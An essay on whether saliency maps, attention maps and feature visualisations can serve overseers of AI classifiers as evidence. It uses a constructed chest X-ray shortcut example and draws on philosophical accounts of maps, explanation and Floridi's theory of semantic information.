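# Saliency maps, attention maps and feature visualisations as evidence about how a model works

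## What the three displays show and who reads them

Saliency maps, attention maps and feature visualisations, here called displays, are images that a program computes from a neural network for people who want to know how it works. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each part of an input, such as a photograph, by its importance to the network's output. An attention map shows the weights that a transformer, a common type of network, uses to mix information from different parts of its input. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that a program has adjusted until it strongly activates one chosen component of the network.

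People want such pictures because they learn almost nothing from inspecting the network directly. Engineers choose the general design, the learning procedure and the training data, but, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they do not choose the final values of the network's internal numbers. They can read those numbers, but the chest X-ray network that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* had 6,963,081 of them, and a printout would not help a doctor who wondered why the network had flagged her patient. A display gives her something she can take in at a glance, though researchers disagree about how much she can learn about the network from it.

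### Neural networks in outline

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a black-and-white X-ray. Each layer consists of many small calculators called units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as turning negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. Researchers also speak of a direction in a layer, meaning a blend of several units in fixed proportions, because a network may respond to a pattern through such a blend rather than through any single unit.

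During training, a program runs many labelled examples through the network in small batches and slightly adjusts the weights after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the labels. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each new input.

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. Its last layer produces one number for each category, called the class score, and a higher score counts in favour of that category. A further step usually converts the scores into probabilities, but a product may show only a flag when the score passes a threshold that its developers chose.

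For a given image and category, the gradient of the score with respect to the image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, showing how much the score would rise or fall if that pixel were very slightly brighter. A computer obtains the whole list in a single backward pass through the layers, which takes little computation. The gradient concerns only very small changes to the image, and a pixel's number can be different once the rest of the image has changed.

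*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer treats its input as a list of items, usually words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a row of numbers. Every layer updates each item's row with a weighted blend of information from the items in the list, and the proportions of that blend are the attention weights. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to images by cutting each image into small square patches and treating each patch like a word.

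### The displays and their usual readings

A program makes a saliency map from a trained classifier, one image and one category. The map is a second image of the same shape, in which the brightness or colour of each spot shows how important that spot is to the category's score. It normally appears as a translucent heatmap over the original. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the class score, using the gradient to measure influence. Other methods measure importance differently, and some score whole regions at once. Most people read the bright areas as what the network based its answer on. Simonyan and colleagues also expected the bright pixels to coincide with the object, and used their maps to find objects in photographs. That is a slightly different reading, since a pixel can affect a score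 without lying on the object.

An attention map also belongs to one input. As a transformer processes a sentence, a program records the attention weights and displays them as a grid with a row and a column for every word, where a strong shade means that one word draws heavily on another. *AttentionViz* (2023), a paper on visualising transformers, gives the example "The brown capybara is sleeping now", in which one might expect a high weight between "capybara" and "is" and a low one between "brown" and "now". An image transformer like the one Dosovitskiy and colleagues built has an extra item, the classification token, whose final state supplies the answer. The program takes the weights with which this token draws on each patch of the image and lays them over the picture in the patches' original positions. The result looks much like a saliency map, but it shows numbers that the transformer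 uses in its own calculation, whereas a saliency map comes from a separate calculation about the score.

A model also produces many attention maps for each image, because each layer contains several heads, which are attention calculations that run side by side with different weights. The smallest of the main models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for a single image. Somebody has to choose among these maps or combine them before an overseer sees anything.

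The name "attention" makes it easy to read these maps as a record of where the network looks. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of their design, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that their network attends to the regions that matter for classifying the image. Some recent papers still read the maps this way. *Subtoken Vision Transformer for Fine-grained Recognition* (2026) takes the classification token's weights to reflect the model's focus on the parts of an object that distinguish it from similar ones. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes the map as showing where the token "looks", with the verb in quotation marks.

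A feature visualisation is an image generated without an input photograph. The researcher picks a unit, a direction or a category, and a program starts from random noise and changes the image in small steps, each of which raises the chosen activation or score. The result is often a strange picture, such as a field of fur, a tangle of curves or balls that merge into one another. People usually take it to show what the unit detects. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes the method as a way to answer questions about what a network, or a part of it, is "looking for". It contrasts this with attribution, the study of which part of a given example caused the network to respond as it did, which includes saliency maps. Google Research's short companion summary, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), uses the pictures to support an account of one whole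 image network, in which early layers detect edges and later ones build these up into textures, patterns and finally parts of objects.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which give the reasons for one output, from global ones, which cover the overall logic of a model. Saliency maps and attention maps are local. Feature visualisations are harder to classify. They look global because they do not depend on any particular input, but each one concerns a single component out of thousands.

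### The overseer

An overseer is a person or body that must judge whether a model is fit for use and reads a display to do so. Examples are a developer deciding whether to release a model or retrain it, an auditor examining it for a buyer, a regulator deciding whether to approve it, and a clinician deciding whether to rely on its prediction for a patient.

These people need different knowledge. Zednik gives the example of a bank's system for estimating loan risk, with roles taken from earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues. A teller enters the applicant's data, a back-office employee decides on the loan, engineers maintain the system, and an examiner checks that it complies with privacy and anti-discrimination law. The teller can do her job if she knows what the input fields and the risk figure mean. The engineers have to find the internal quantities they could change to improve the system.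 Building on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Zednik holds that a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, when she lacks the knowledge that would explain its behaviour for her purposes.

If that is right, the same heatmap may be useful to one overseer but not to another. The clinician is deciding about a single X-ray, while the regulator is deciding about every X-ray the product will process after approval, including those from hospitals that contributed no training data. A display of one case is relevant to the regulator's decision only if something links that case to the others.

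*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes how medical software shows a heatmap with every prediction, in the expectation that whoever reads it will notice when the model is using the wrong part of the image. Such a check is needed because classifiers often do worse at a new hospital, and many of the resulting errors are silent, meaning that the wrong output looks as confident as a correct one. International consensus guidance on trustworthy AI in health care lists explainability among its six guiding principles. Chapagai and colleagues nonetheless say there is only thin evidence that heatmaps can serve as this check.

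Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer has to interpret a system's output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available". She also has to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces, and must be able to disregard or reverse the output. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, which carries the same article with its current dates, these rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. A saliency map is an obvious candidate for an interpretation tool, but the overseer's duty is to interpret correctly, and having the map does not settle how to read it correctly.

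### A constructed example: the marker in the corner

In a fictitious example, a company trains a classifier to flag pneumonia in chest X-rays, using images from two hospitals. The first hospital treats many severely ill patients, and its machines print a small marker in the upper corner of every image. The second sees little pneumonia and prints no marker. The marker and the disease therefore tend to occur together in the training images. Training could lower the error rate by making the pneumonia score rise with cloudy areas in the lungs, with the marker, or with some mixture of the two. In each case, the classifier could do well on new images from the same two hospitals. But if it depended on the marker, it would miss sick patients at a third hospital that prints no marker.

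The overseer has to decide whether this third hospital, where she works, should use the classifier. The company shows her an X-ray from the first hospital that the classifier correctly flagged for pneumonia, with a saliency map laid over it. On the map, the marker is bright red and the lungs are almost dark.

Parts of this story have real precedents. Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Technicians place a small metal token on the patient to show left and right, and the tokens often appeared in ways specific to the site. When the researchers trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, its heatmaps highlighted the token. This makes it plausible that a pneumonia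 classifier could use the token, but it isn't direct evidence that one did, because the network was trained to recognise hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, come closer to the constructed case. They trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 itself, and the saliency maps frequently highlighted the left-right markers, whose style differed between the source of the positive images and the source of the negative ones.

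People draw reassurance from heatmaps in the same way. *A free web service for fast COVID-19 classification of chest X-Ray images* (2020) reports maps that were bright around the lungs and dark over printed letters, and concludes that the network ignores the letters when it makes its prediction. The overseer in the constructed example might have approved the classifier if she had seen that pattern. Both alarm and reassurance depend on inferring that the model relies on an area because the area is bright on the map.

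The overseer could draw several conclusions from the red marker in her picture. She might conclude that the marker raised the score of this one X-ray, or that the classifier would not have flagged the patient without it. She might think that the classifier depends on markers in general and will fail at her hospital. She might also infer that it makes no use of the lungs, because they are dark in the picture. Some of these conclusions could be true while others are false, and they support different decisions. The marker could have raised this score even if the classifier also reads lungs well, but a general dependence on markers would be reason enough to reject the classifier. She has to decide from one picture, so she needs to know which of these conclusions it supports.

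## Why an image is not yet a claim about a model

Any conclusion that the overseer might draw from the red marker is a statement. She can assert it, a colleague can deny it, and either can use it as a premise in an argument about buying the classifier. Philosophers call what a statement expresses a proposition, which is either true or false. "The classifier relies on the marker" and its German translation express the same proposition, so they have the same propositional content. The heatmap has content too, because different scores would have produced a different picture. But its content is non-propositional, meaning that nobody can assert it, deny it or use it as a premise until someone states what the picture shows.

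Some philosophers use a broader definition, which counts any content as propositional if it separates the ways the world could be into those that fit it and those that don't. By this definition, maps and photographs qualify. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, grants that one could replace a picture with an extremely long sentence that gives the colour of every pixel. A heatmap with 224 rows and 224 columns easily becomes 50,176 statements of the form "this pixel got this score". Even if they were all true, the overseer would still not know whether to use the classifier at her hospital. She needs a much shorter statement about the classifier, which isn't on the list. Camp prefers a narrower definition because the broad one ignores how people use sentences, maps and pictures.

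### What people can do with a map

Maps are a good comparison for heatmaps because in both, a position stands for a place somewhere else and a colour has a fixed meaning. In *Thinking with maps* (2007), Camp remarked that philosophers focus almost exclusively on language, although people use maps, charts and diagrams all the time.

A map is accurate if things in the world lie in the same arrangement as their symbols on the paper. Accuracy comes in degrees and depends on the purpose, whereas truth seems to be all or nothing. Some philosophers think this difference separates pictures from propositions. Camp doesn't think the contrast is so sharp, since people also call maps true or false and call books accurate.

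Maps are also good guides to action. The philosopher Greenberg describes their literal content as the way objects and properties are spread over an area, which is what a driver needs to know to get from the grocery store to the gas station. Camp adds that a map shows many relations at once. If a mapmaker moves the symbol for the post office, its distance from every other building on the map changes. Someone who kept the same information in a list of sentences would have to correct each one and might miss some. A heatmap also shows many relations at once, so the overseer sees immediately that the red patch is in the corner, outside the lungs and far from the heart.

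The drawback is that a symbol on a map can only mean that something is at that place. Sentences are more flexible. Camp lists four features of how propositions are built: they combine a few separate parts, the parts can be of almost any kind, the parts play different roles (so "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" mean different things), and the result can become part of something larger. A doctor can therefore write "no patient whom the classifier flagged last month would have escaped the flag if the technician had removed the marker", but she would have trouble drawing it.

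### Negation, generality and conditions on a heatmap

Suppose the company wants to tell the overseer that the marker was not why the classifier flagged the patient. A heatmap can show this only by leaving the marker dark, so it matters what a dark area means. *Predication and cartographic representation* (Rescorla, 2009) discusses the corresponding question for maps. If a map has a colour for mountains, readers assume that there are no mountains where the colour is missing. Rescorla calls this the Absence Intuition and notes that sentences don't work this way, since calling one place mountainous does not imply that other places are flat. Camp finds the intuition weaker for informal maps. If someone sketches the way to a party and draws a gas station just before an important turn, nobody concludes that the route has no other gas stations.

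The overseer would need to know which kind of map she has. A gradient heatmap shows only how the score responds to very slight changes in the image, so even if the marker is dark, the classifier might still change its answer if somebody removed the marker. For the same reason, the dark lungs in her picture are not good evidence that the classifier ignores lungs. Some heatmaps use a second colour, such as blue, for areas that lowered the score, but this colour doesn't mark areas the classifier ignored, because those areas affected the score.

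General statements are even harder to express with an image. In Camp's example, a mapmaker cannot represent that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun. He can draw a gun beside every red shirt and rely on readers to assume that he left nobody out, but the map then shows particular people in particular places. A heatmap covers a single image, so it is even less able to express "in all images from this hospital, the classifier relies on the marker". The company could average the heatmaps of a thousand images, but the marker's average score would be 0.4 whether it scored 0.4 in every image or 0.8 in half of them and zero in the rest. Somebody has to go through the cases, put the result into words, and decide whether it holds for images outside the thousand.

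Camp allows that a mapmaker could express a conditional by using a solid colour for the "if" part and stripes for the "then" part, but readers would need a key to understand the stripes. "If the marker were missing, the classifier would not flag this patient" poses a further difficulty because it concerns a second image that the heatmap does not cover. The company could settle the question without a heatmap by erasing the marker, running the classifier again and printing both answers.

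These limits are not absolute. Camp describes a map on which the hue of each region shows its most common disease, the strength of the colour shows how frequent the disease is, and the texture shows how reliable the data are. A designer could add reliability to a heatmap in the same way. Camp's argument concerns maps with fixed rules for reading them, and she thinks it far from obvious that pictures have such rules. Saliency maps and attention maps do have a rule that links colours to numbers, but a feature visualisation has no key. A patch of fur in it could stand for fur, for any fine texture, or for nothing that the unit needs, so the reader has to supply even more of the claim.

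### Three claims about one red patch

Someone who points at the red marker and says "it's the marker" could mean any of the following:

- a report of the calculation: this region got a score of 0.8;
- a claim about the model: the output depends on this region;
- a claim about the world: disease is visible here.

If the program ran correctly, a heatmap accurately reports that a pixel scored 0.8, but what that number means depends on the program. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, compare several methods that work backwards through the network and produce heatmaps. With the plain gradient, 0.8 is the rate at which the class score changes with the pixel's brightness. In layer-wise relevance propagation, it is the pixel's share of the output, and the shares of all the pixels add up to roughly the whole. Integrated gradients compares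 the image with a reference image, so the number depends on which reference was chosen. Mattioli and colleagues argue that these technical differences reflect different assumptions about what an explanation is, and even about whether there are true propositions that would explain a model's behaviour on a given input.

The report can be true when both of the other claims are false, as a small invented classifier shows. For one patient, its pneumonia score is

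s = 3 + 0.8 × |b − 0.5|,

where b is the brightness of the marker, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the 3 comes from the lungs. Two ordinary units can compute the last term, one for brightness above 0.5 and one for brightness below it. The product flags the patient if s is greater than 2.5.

The marker in the patient's X-ray is white, so b is 1 and the score is 3.4. The gradient at this point is 0.8, and a heatmap that gives the marker 0.8 correctly shows the gradient. Painting the marker black also gives a score of 3.4, and the score never falls below 3 at any brightness in between, so the product flags this patient whatever the marker's brightness. A printed marker also shows no disease. The example is artificial, but real networks have every property it uses. Experiments are needed to find out how often real heatmaps mislead in this way.

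The claim about the model can also be true when the claim about the world is false, as happens if a classifier depends on the marker, as the overseer fears. The opposite case is easier to miss. Suppose a heatmap is bright over a cloudy part of the lung, and a radiologist confirms that the patient has pneumonia. She checked the claim about the world by looking at the X-ray. Her diagnosis doesn't show that the classifier used the cloudy area, because the classifier could have raised its flag because of the marker.

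Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, report a similar worry from Durán and Jongsma, who write about AI in medicine. A layperson who sees an appealing heatmap comes to believe that it represents how the network reached its output. Durán and Jongsma consider this belief unjustified because, for all she knows, the method that produced the heatmap is as opaque as the network.

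Researchers can support a claim about a model without an image. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) describes how particle physicists statistically removed certain physical information from the data a network used to tell signal from background. The network's performance collapsed, which is good evidence that it had been using that information, although the result does not show how.

### The objection that heatmaps explain nothing

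Researchers call the field that develops saliency maps and similar methods explainable AI, or XAI, and they often call the outputs explanations. According to Boge and Mosig, several critics, namely Páez, Krishnan and Buijsman, think this use of the word is largely misguided, because the outputs are nothing like the claims or propositions that philosophers expect in an explanation. Applied to heatmaps, the objection runs as follows:

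1. An explanation of an output consists of statements that give the reasons for it.
2. A heatmap, taken by itself, makes no statement.
3. Therefore a heatmap, taken by itself, is not an explanation.

The obvious remedy is to add a caption, such as "the classifier flagged this patient because of the marker". But the caption then has to be true, and this is where Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, sees the real difficulty. He relies on factivity, the condition that everything in an explanation must be true. His argument has this shape:

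1. An explanation must be true.
2. An explanation of a deep neural network's output would therefore have to describe truthfully what produced that output.
3. Nobody can give such a description.
4. Therefore nobody can explain the output in this strict sense.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher think that anyone could explain an output by listing the input and all the weights, because the output can be deduced from them. The list would be enormous, but they don't think length stops something from being an explanation. Páez replies that the effect of one input on the output depends on all the other inputs, so nobody can connect the weights to features that people recognise. Páez also argues that many different settings of the weights would perform equally well, so nobody can verify which of them produced the output.

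The second reply is weak because an engineer who has the finished network can read its weights, even if the training data doesn't determine a unique set. The first reply identifies a real obstacle to people understanding a true description, but it doesn't show that no such description exists.

Páez's argument is stronger for simplified stand-ins for a network. The method LIME, for instance, builds a stand-in by hiding different parts of an image, recording how the network responds, and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such a stand-in must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original completely, nobody would need the original.

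Factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true, is less of a problem for a gradient heatmap, which shows an exact property of the network at one image. But the heatmap doesn't explain why the network produced its output. Páez also objects that saliency methods show users which features were relevant to a prediction, but not why.

### Understanding without strict truth

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends explainable AI (XAI) by comparing it to simplified scientific models. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely assumes that gas molecules exert no forces on one another, yet a student who knows the law can work out what will happen when she heats a sealed container. As Knoks and Raleigh summarise Fleisher's view, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation containing information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. LIME's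 simple model can provide such information even though it matches the network imperfectly, so Fleisher sees no objection in principle to using it.

Páez is closer to this position than his title suggests. He wants to replace explanation with understanding as the goal, and he measures understanding by what a person can do. Someone who understands a system can predict what it would do if things were different, and perhaps repair or improve it. On this account, understanding does not require strict truth, and it may not require statements either. Páez quotes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's view that maps, graphs and diagrams can help a person grasp how things are related, alongside statements or in place of them.

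He still doesn't think heatmaps do well by this standard. He prefers simplified models such as decision trees, in which a user can follow another branch to see what would have led to a different answer. He also cites a study in which saliency maps did very little to help people predict a network's output for new images. On his account, whether a heatmap can produce understanding is an open question that researchers can test.

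Both sides can accept that a heatmap by itself makes no statement. They disagree about whether only true statements can give people what they want from an explanation. Páez keeps the strict meaning of "explanation" and looks for understanding elsewhere, while Fleisher allows explanations that simplify and are partly false. Fleisher seems right that falsehood alone is no reason to dismiss a method, since the same rule would dismiss much of science. Knoks and Raleigh agree with him in principle but point out a practical difference. A physicist chooses what to leave out of her model and has a reasonable idea of when it will matter. People who simplify a neural network don't know how it turns inputs into outputs, so they can't tell when the parts they left out will matter.

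The overseer also has reason to want a statement because, on Fleisher's account, she has to accept information before she can use it to understand anything. She can accept that the marker raised the score, but a patch of red contains no claim for her to accept. If she rejects the classifier, she also has to give a reason that the company can dispute. A heatmap may help her find that reason, but somebody has to translate the heatmap into words, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes as pairing a question with an answer. Boge and Mosig would insist that somebody then test the result.

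## Floridi's account of information as question and answer

Floridi (2010), in *Semantic Information and the Correctness Theory of Truth*, tries to explain what makes a piece of information true. He compares his method to reverse engineering. He takes apart a plain statement, "the beer is in the fridge", as someone might take apart a machine to see how it works, and the parts he finds are a question and an answer. He wants the result to hold for maps, pictures, traffic lights, train timetables and fire alarms too, so he starts from a definition that covers all of them.

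### Why information has to be true

Floridi defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and true. The data can be words, the lines of a diagram or the frames of a video. They are well formed if they follow the rules of their code, and meaningful if the code gives them a meaning. Data that meet these two conditions are what he calls content, which may be true or false. Only true content is information. He compares "false information" to "false friend", an expression for someone who isn't a friend at all. In symbols, he writes

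Iₐp → p,

which means that a person a holds the information that p only if p is true. A false belief about the beer is still a belief, but nobody can hold the information that the beer is in the fridge when it is in the car.

An older theory, by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, had no such condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes, it measures the information in a sentence by how improbable the sentence is. If its probability is P, it carries log₂(1/P) bits. A sentence with a probability of one in eight carries three bits, and one that is certain to be true carries none. The theory has a problem with contradictions, which have a probability of zero and so carry infinitely many bits. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result and wrote that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true". For Floridi,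 a contradiction carries no information because it is never true.

Floridi's condition that information must be true excludes some useful false statements. If a caterer has to feed exactly 200 guests, "there will be 201 guests" is false and so isn't information, but it would help her more than the true statement "there will be between 100 and 200 guests". Floridi deals with such cases by separating information from informativeness, which a false statement can have, and he treats relevance in another theory. Some philosophers reject the truth condition.

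### Translating a map into statements

Statements are easier to analyse than maps, so Floridi first argues that people can turn the information in a map into statements. His example is the London Underground map, and he describes two ways of conveying it over the phone.

In the first, the caller reads out the position and colour of each square of a grid, and the listener colours in the same squares on graph paper. This is a syntactic translation, and it succeeds if the listener ends up with a copy of the map, even if they don't realise that it shows a railway. Camp's extremely long sentence about the colour of every pixel would be this kind of translation.

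In the second, the caller looks at the map and tells the listener how to get from one station to another. This is a semantic translation. The listener may not know what the map looks like, but she can test the translation by making the trip.

Floridi needs the semantic kind to be possible in every case, at least in principle. He argues by supposing the opposite:

1. Suppose the map contains some information that nobody could ever put into words.
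2. Two people looking at the map could then point to this information, but neither could state it.
3. The information concerns stations, connections and routes, which are the kind of thing that people can describe in words.
4. The supposition is therefore absurd.

The argument depends on the third step, which Floridi supports only briefly. He refers to a tradition going back to Leibniz that regards natural languages as "semantically omnipotent", and says that anyone who doubts this has to show where language fails. A reader who is still unconvinced can treat the restriction to statements as a convenience. The argument is most persuasive for something like the Underground map, because its designers drew it to give travellers a known range of facts using a known code.

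Floridi claims that people can translate any of the map's information at the right level of abstraction, meaning the kind and degree of detail that they need. He doesn't claim that anyone could translate the whole map at once, or even one part of it in every kind of detail. A traveller changing trains, for example, needs the name of the next line but not the exact shade of its colour on the paper. The translation has to be true if the picture is, but it doesn't have to be equivalent to the picture. Whatever Floridi shows about the truth of "there is some beer in the fridge" therefore also applies to a photograph that conveys the same thing.

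### Splitting the statement in two

Floridi next divides the statement into a query and a result, a step he calls polarisation. "The beer is in the fridge" becomes "Where is the beer?" and "In the fridge". A query is any request for data, so it could also be an order ("tell me where the beer is") or words typed into a search engine. The result fills, or in his term "saturates", the gap that the query leaves open.

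Floridi's account of information as question and answer doesn't require an actual conversation. He imagines a language in which Mary cannot make statements, so instead of "The beer is in the fridge" she has to say "Where is the beer? In the fridge." Her question marks the missing information, which her answer then supplies. She isn't testing anyone or checking something she already knows.

A query has a definite meaning only if three things are settled: its context, its level of abstraction and its purpose. Floridi attaches all three to the formula:

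information = [query + result], for a given context, level of abstraction and purpose.

The context is the situation in which someone asks where the beer is, including whether anyone has bought any. The level of abstraction determines what counts as an answer. If the person asking knows that there is beer and wants its exact location, "somewhere" would be a joke or a mistake about the level. The purpose of the question might be to make sure that nobody has left the beer in the car.

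These settings can change whether an answer is right. Snow, milk and teeth are all white, but it doesn't follow that they are the same colour. Whether they are depends on how finely someone needs to distinguish colours and why. Someone redecorating a living room may say they are the same, while someone replacing a tooth would have to say they aren't. Floridi denies that this makes truth relative, because the question has one correct answer once the three settings are fixed. The mistake is to combine statements whose settings differ.

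### Reducing the answer to yes or no

"Where is the beer?" still leaves some of the content in the answer, since only the answer mentions the fridge. It also has more than one correct answer, because the beer is in the kitchen as well. Floridi removes both complications by rewriting the pair as a yes-or-no (Boolean) question and its answer: "Is the beer in the fridge?" and "Yes". He calls this normalisation. Each question then has exactly one correct answer, and negative facts fit the same form. If there is no red wine in the fridge, the information is "Is the red wine in the fridge?" and "No".

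The question now mentions the beer, the fridge and the relation between them, so all the content is in the question. The answer adds very little, and information theory can measure how little. If there are N equally likely messages, each one carries log₂(N) bits, so tossing one fair coin gives one bit and tossing two gives two. A biased coin gives less on average because its result is easier to predict. If it lands heads nine times out of ten, a toss gives about 0.47 bits on average, and a coin with two heads gives none. A yes-or-no answer is like a coin toss, so it gives at most one bit on average.

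Suppose, to extend Floridi's example, that the beer is equally likely to be in the fridge, the cupboard, the hall or the car. The answer to "Where is the beer?" then gives two bits. The answer to "Is the beer in the fridge?" gives about 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is probably no, which leaves three places to search.

In real life, someone can ask the second question only if she has already thought of the fridge. Floridi admits that people often lack much more than a yes or a no. He can ignore this because he starts with a complete piece of information and splits it into a question and an answer, so he already has the content to put into the question. Normalisation can therefore be used to analyse information that somebody already has, but not to work out which question to ask.

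### Accepting the question and answering it

Even a single "yes" has two functions, which Floridi calls verification and validation, terms he takes from software engineering. Engineers verify a program by checking that they are building it according to its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users require. Neither term has its usual philosophical meaning here.

Anyone who answers a question with either yes or no verifies it, by accepting that it is a proper question, asked in the right context, at the right level of abstraction and for the right purpose. "Is the fridge in the beer?" fails verification because neither answer would be appropriate. Validation depends on which answer the person gives, since they approve the question's content by answering yes and reject it by answering no.

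The person answering cannot challenge a badly framed question with a yes or a no, so someone has to point out the problem in other words. In a house with two fridges, for example, a person who asks about "the fridge" and hears only "yes" is left to assume that both people mean the same one.

Floridi uses verification to deal with some famous paradoxes. "This sentence is false" becomes the question "Is this sentence false?" and the answer "Yes". But "this sentence" now refers to a question, and questions are neither true nor false, so there is nothing for the answer to confirm. "Do Cretans always lie?" is a valid question, but a Cretan's answer to it would be worthless, whether yes or no. A Cretan's claim that Cretans never lie is worthless for the same reason. Floridi concludes that nobody can find out whether a source is reliable just by asking it.

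### Correct answers and commutation

Floridi has now replaced "the statement is true" with "yes is the correct answer to the question", so he has to explain what makes an answer correct. He turns to what people can do with an answer. Borrowing the idea of an accurate model from statistics would make his account of truth circular, because statisticians call a measurement accurate when it is close to the true value.

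For Floridi, a question and its answer together produce a model, meaning a partial description of some system. In the example, the system is the fridge and its contents, and the model describes the fridge as having beer in it. Floridi says that a good model acts as a proxy. In computing, a proxy is a program that stands in for another one, so that users can reach a distant service through it. A proxy doesn't have to resemble what it stands in for, so he compares the fit between model and system to that between a key and a lock, and rejects comparisons with mirrors and photocopies.

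He takes the other idea, commutation, from category theory, a branch of mathematics. A diagram of arrows commutes if every route between the same two points gives the same result. For example, converting two prices from pounds to euros and then adding them gives the same total, apart from rounding, as adding them first and then converting the sum.

In Floridi's example, someone upstairs asks whether the beer is in the fridge, and someone in the kitchen says yes. The person upstairs now has a model of the fridge's contents, which she can consult instead of going down to look. If the answer is correct, she learns that the beer is there whether she consults the model or opens the fridge, so her access to the model commutes with her access to the fridge.

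The whole theory is then a chain, in which each step holds if and only if the next one does:

1. "The beer is in the fridge" is semantic information.
2. "The beer is in the fridge" is true.
3. "Yes" is the correct answer to "Is the beer in the fridge?"
4. The question and the answer together produce an adequate model of the fridge.
5. The model is a proxy for the fridge, and access to the model gives access to the fridge.
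6. Anyone who can read the model can thereby read the fridge.

Floridi takes "read" from computer science, where it means to sense and retrieve data. Computers can also write, or change, data, and in rare cases people can change a system by changing its model. For example, a priest who says "the name of this girl is Mary" at a baptism gives her that name, and a dictator who says that a train is not leaving the station keeps it there.

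A statement is false when commutation fails. If someone asks whether the earth has two moons and is told yes, her model has two moons, but an astronomer who looks at the sky will find only one. Floridi treats falsehood as the absence of truth and thinks it needs no further explanation.

### A second way of looking

Commutation involves two routes, so nobody can check a model by consulting it again. Floridi adapts Wittgenstein's remark about a person who buys a second copy of the same newspaper to find out whether the first told the truth. She needs another way to learn about the events. Floridi writes that we grasp the world with pincers and not with a harpoon, since we need one way to identify and describe the system and another to check the description. Scientists do this when they compare a model's predictions with what they then observe. Software testers check a program against a trusted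 source, which they call an oracle.

The second route doesn't have to lead to the bare facts. Someone could check the statement about the beer by looking in the fridge, remembering that she put the beer there, or asking a person who knows. Floridi says that in each case she compares one model with another that she treats as more basic, and that the context, level of abstraction and purpose determine which model that is. He considers this a modest position in the spirit of Kant, because it makes no claims about how the world is apart from all our descriptions of it. He also insists that not every model is acceptable, since the fridge still limits what anyone can find in it.

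Agreement between two routes is weak evidence if both depend on the same source. Suppose the person in the kitchen says yes because "put beer in fridge" is ticked off on a list, and the person upstairs checks the answer against the same list. The two routes will agree even if the beer is still in the car.

Floridi requires only that the second route exist "at least in principle". An answer can be correct even if nobody has checked it, just as a fridge that nobody has opened can contain beer. But someone who has to rely on the answer cannot check it by a route that exists only in principle.

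### Information without knowledge

A person can hold true information by luck. In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so it shows the right time. According to Floridi, she holds the information about the time but doesn't know the time. A student who memorises a geometrical proof without understanding it is in a similar position.

Floridi (2010), in *Semantic information and the network theory of account*, asks what has to be added. He argues that reliability is not enough, so even a reliable watch would not by itself have given its owner knowledge. In his example, an Oracle answers yes/no questions by tossing a magic coin that always lands on the correct side. A Scribe asks the questions and records that Berlin is in Germany, that it is not the capital of France, and that it became the capital of reunified Germany in 1990.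 The Scribe would be foolish not to trust the coin, but Floridi denies that the Scribe knows any of these things.

Floridi thinks the problem is that the entries do not support one another. With an ordinary coin, the probability that two entries are both right would be the product of their separate probabilities, because one correct entry would make no difference to the next. The magic coin hides this independence by making every entry certain, but the scroll still contains only separate facts, and the Scribe cannot use one to explain another. The example is meant to challenge the view that a true belief from a reliable source is already knowledge, and someone who holds that view will not accept Floridi's verdict.

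Floridi argues that the Scribe lacks answers to the questions that each piece of information raises about itself, which he calls "how come" questions. Suppose we ask how come the water in an electric kettle is boiling. One answer is that Mary would like some tea, which gives the purpose. Another is that she filled the kettle and turned it on, which gives the history. A third gives the mechanism, which is that current is flowing through the heating element and the steam has not yet warmed the metal strip that switches it off. An account is a set of correct answers to such questions, and information becomes knowledge when it has one.

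### Accounts as networks

Floridi models an account as a network through which answers flow. The information that needs explaining, such as "the water in the kettle is boiling", is at one end, and a source that can explain it is at the other. Intermediaries such as witnesses, documents, databases and experiments pass the answers along. Each "how come" question becomes one or more yes/no questions, such as "Is the water boiling because Mary wants some tea?", so one can count the answers needed to explain the information, which number ten in Floridi's kettle illustration.

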